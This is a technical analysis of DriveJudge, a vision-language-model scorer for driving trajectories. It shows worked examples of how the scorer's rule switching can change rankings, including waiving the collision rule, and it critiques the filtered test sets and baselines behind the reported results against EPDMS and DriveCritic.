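The product covers at-fault collisions, drivable area and driving direction. The weighted average covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. When the VLM switches off a rule in the product, that rule's factor becomes 1. When it switches off a rule in the average, it removes both the rule's points and its weight.

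#### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a van blocks the lane. One trajectory moves into the oncoming lane to pass it, scoring 0 for lane keeping, ½ for driving direction and 0.9 for progress. Another waits behind the van and scores 0.3 for progress. Neither loses points on any other rule. Sun and colleagues take their weights from the NAVSIM scores, so let time to collision and progress have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and comfort a weight of 2:

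| Trajectory | Rules switched off | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van | None | ½ × (5 + 4.5 + 0 + 2) / 14 | 0.41 |
| Wait | None | (5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2) / 14 | 0.75 |
| Pass the van | Lane keeping, direction | (5 + 4.5 + 2) / 12 | 0.96 |
| Wait | Lane keeping, direction | (5 + 1.5 + 2) / 12 | 0.71 |
| Wait | Progress | (5 + 2 + 2) / 9 | 1.00 |

Waiting scores higher than passing when every rule applies, but passing scores higher if the VLM marks the lane-keeping and driving-direction rules as unsuitable for the scene. Unlike the NAVSIM filter, this method could waive the penalties for passing even if the recorded driver had waited.

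The VLM may switch off different rules for two trajectories in the same scene, because the picture it receives includes the trajectory it is assessing. If it switches off the lane rules for the passing car and the progress rule for the waiting car, as in the last row, waiting again scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.96. The two scores then measure different things, and the result depends on how much the VLM relaxed the rules for each trajectory. Choosing the rules once per scene would avoid this problem.

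#### Switching off the collision rule

The VLM can also switch off the collision rule. Its instructions list collisions and time to collision as always critical, but they allow "Questionable" as an answer for all seven rules, and the formula does not fix g at 1 for collisions. If the passing car hits the van, it scores 0 for both collisions and time to collision. Its total is then 0 with the collision rule on, but (4.5 + 2) / 7, or 0.93, with collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and driving direction all off.

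Some of the training labels may even teach this. When annotators called a drive reasonable, Sun and colleagues marked a rule to be switched off whenever the drive scored below a threshold on it. The threshold for collisions is 0.9, so a reasonable drive with a collision score of 0 or ½ becomes an example of when to ignore the collision rule. In such cases, the driver probably didn't hit anything, and the recorded position of another vehicle was probably wrong. But a planner's trajectory may really hit something in a scene that looks similar.

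A second stage of training, on DriveCritic's pairs, does little to stop the VLM from wrongly switching off the collision rule. This stage rewards the VLM for ranking a pair correctly, but neither trajectory in these pairs has a collision. Switching the rule on or off therefore leaves both totals unchanged, and the VLM earns the same reward either way. An engineer could solve the problem by fixing g at 1 for collisions, but this would penalise some drives because of faulty data.

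### DriveJudge's results

The first test used 1,083 windows, 23.3% of them labelled unreasonable. Sun and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen reasonable drive above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. A score unrelated to the labels would have an AUC of about 50%.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge, before training | 56.1% |
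| VLM trained to give a score directly | 68.7% |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | 78.0% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% |

The improvement of 21 points over EPDMS came from the training, since an untrained VLM that chose the rules did slightly worse than applying all of them. The written rules still contributed, because the trained VLM did about 9 points better when it chose among them than when it gave a score directly. The 57.7% is weak evidence about EPDMS on ordinary driving, because the researchers had selected drives with low rule scores. The human-reference filter couldn't have helped, because these were the human drivers' own trajectories and it would have excused every rule they failed completely.

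In a yes-or-no test, DriveJudge classified 81% to 84% of the windows correctly, depending on the cut-off. Calling every drive reasonable would have been right 76.7% of the time. DriveJudge is therefore useful for ranking doubtful drives, but it makes many mistakes when accepting or rejecting them.

The rules limit what DriveJudge can achieve. To set the thresholds for its training labels, the researchers used the annotators' own answers to decide which rules to switch off, and the resulting scores still matched only 93.8% of those answers. The seven rules also don't cover every fault. The paper gives running a red light as one example of unreasonable driving, but DriveJudge has no traffic-light rule. A car that ran a red light and did everything else perfectly would score 1 whichever rules the VLM chose.

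#### The 862 pairs

For the second test, Sun and colleagues used DriveCritic's test pairs. They write that GPT-4 produced the labels and people verified them. However, Song and colleagues, who made the dataset, report that their main author labelled the test pairs and that GPT-5 labelled only part of the training set. Sun and colleagues removed pairs in which they saw no clear preference, leaving 862 of the 1,166. On these, the larger DriveJudge model agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time and DriveCritic 76.3%.

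The removal changed what the test measures. ADE always chooses the recorded driver, and it scored 70.53% on the remaining pairs (608 of 862). The annotator had originally preferred the recorded driver in 912 pairs. If the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the recorded driver in all 304 removed pairs.

That is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower driver. The matching counts don't prove that these are the same pairs, but the EPDMS results support it. EPDMS gets every such pair wrong, so removing them should keep its correct answers at 483 and raise its agreement to 56.0%, which is close to the 56.5% that Sun and colleagues report.

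If so, the faster trajectory is right in every progress-only pair that remains. Some of the removed pairs may well have been toss-ups, such as a choice between creeping forward and standing still. But a filter for toss-ups should have removed some pairs with the opposite label too. The shortened test can no longer show whether DriveJudge can identify when a car should give up progress for caution, which was half of DriveCritic's purpose. The removal is also the only evidence of how a second group of people judged these pairs. They found no clear preference in 26% of them, although Song and colleagues had already discarded the ambiguous ones.

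The training may have favoured DriveJudge as well. After learning from the labelled windows, the smaller model matched the human choice in only 58.8% of the pairs. Training on DriveCritic's pairs raised this to 80.6%. Sun and colleagues cut that training set from 4,564 pairs to 3,597 using the same standard they applied to the test set, whereas Song and colleagues trained DriveCritic on the full set. Part of the 6.5-point difference may therefore come from training on labels that better matched the shortened test.

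Both papers also lack a filtered EPDMS baseline. Under the earlier assumptions, EPDMS with its filter would agree with about 75% of the 862 pairs if half of the lane pairs were mirror pairs, and 84% if a quarter were. The 84% would be higher than DriveJudge's agreement rate. Running the official score on these pairs would give the actual rate with little effort.

EPDMS and DriveJudge have so far ranked whole planners almost identically. Sun and colleagues used both to score eight planners on the ordinary NAVSIM test split, although Cao and colleagues discourage using EPDMS this way because it skips the follow-up scenes. DriveJudge gave every planner a higher score, but the only change in the ranking was that the third and fourth planners swapped places. Rules that depend on context matter most in particular scenes, so averaging over thousands of scenes largely hides their effect.

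### What each design keeps of the written rules

| | EPDMS | DriveCritic | DriveJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Written formulas | Images, with written formulas for lane keeping and progress | Written formulas for seven rules |
| Which rules count | All, except those the human driver failed | Learned | The VLM chooses |
| Trade-offs | Written weights | Learned | Written weights for the rules that apply |
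| At-fault collision with a vehicle | Total of 0, unless the filter excuses it | No fixed rule | Total of 0, unless the VLM switches the rule off |
| Output | A number | A choice between two trajectories | A number |

DriveCritic relies the most on human judgement. It can learn that a small drift is acceptable beside a van but not beside a cyclist, without an explicit rule. But its training pairs contain no collisions, red lights or drives off the road, because Song and colleagues kept every other subscore perfect, so its preferences in those cases are unreliable. To use it safely, a planner would give the safety rules priority, as in a rulebook, and use the model only to choose between trajectories that pass them. DriveCritic also gives no score for a single trajectory, so a planner with thousands of candidates would need many comparisons to find the best one.

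DriveJudge gives a score, and an engineer can see which rules went into it, but human judgement can only turn rules on or off. If two trajectories differ in progress and comfort and both rules apply, their ranking depends on the fixed weights of 5 and 2. Suppose people consistently preferred a smooth ride to a jerky one that made 50 percentage points more progress. The jerky ride would still score higher, because its extra progress counts for 2.5 and the smooth ride's comfort for only 2. DriveJudge couldn't learn to give progress slightly less weight. It could learn to ignore progress in such scenes, but then a car that barely moves would get as much credit as one that makes good progress.
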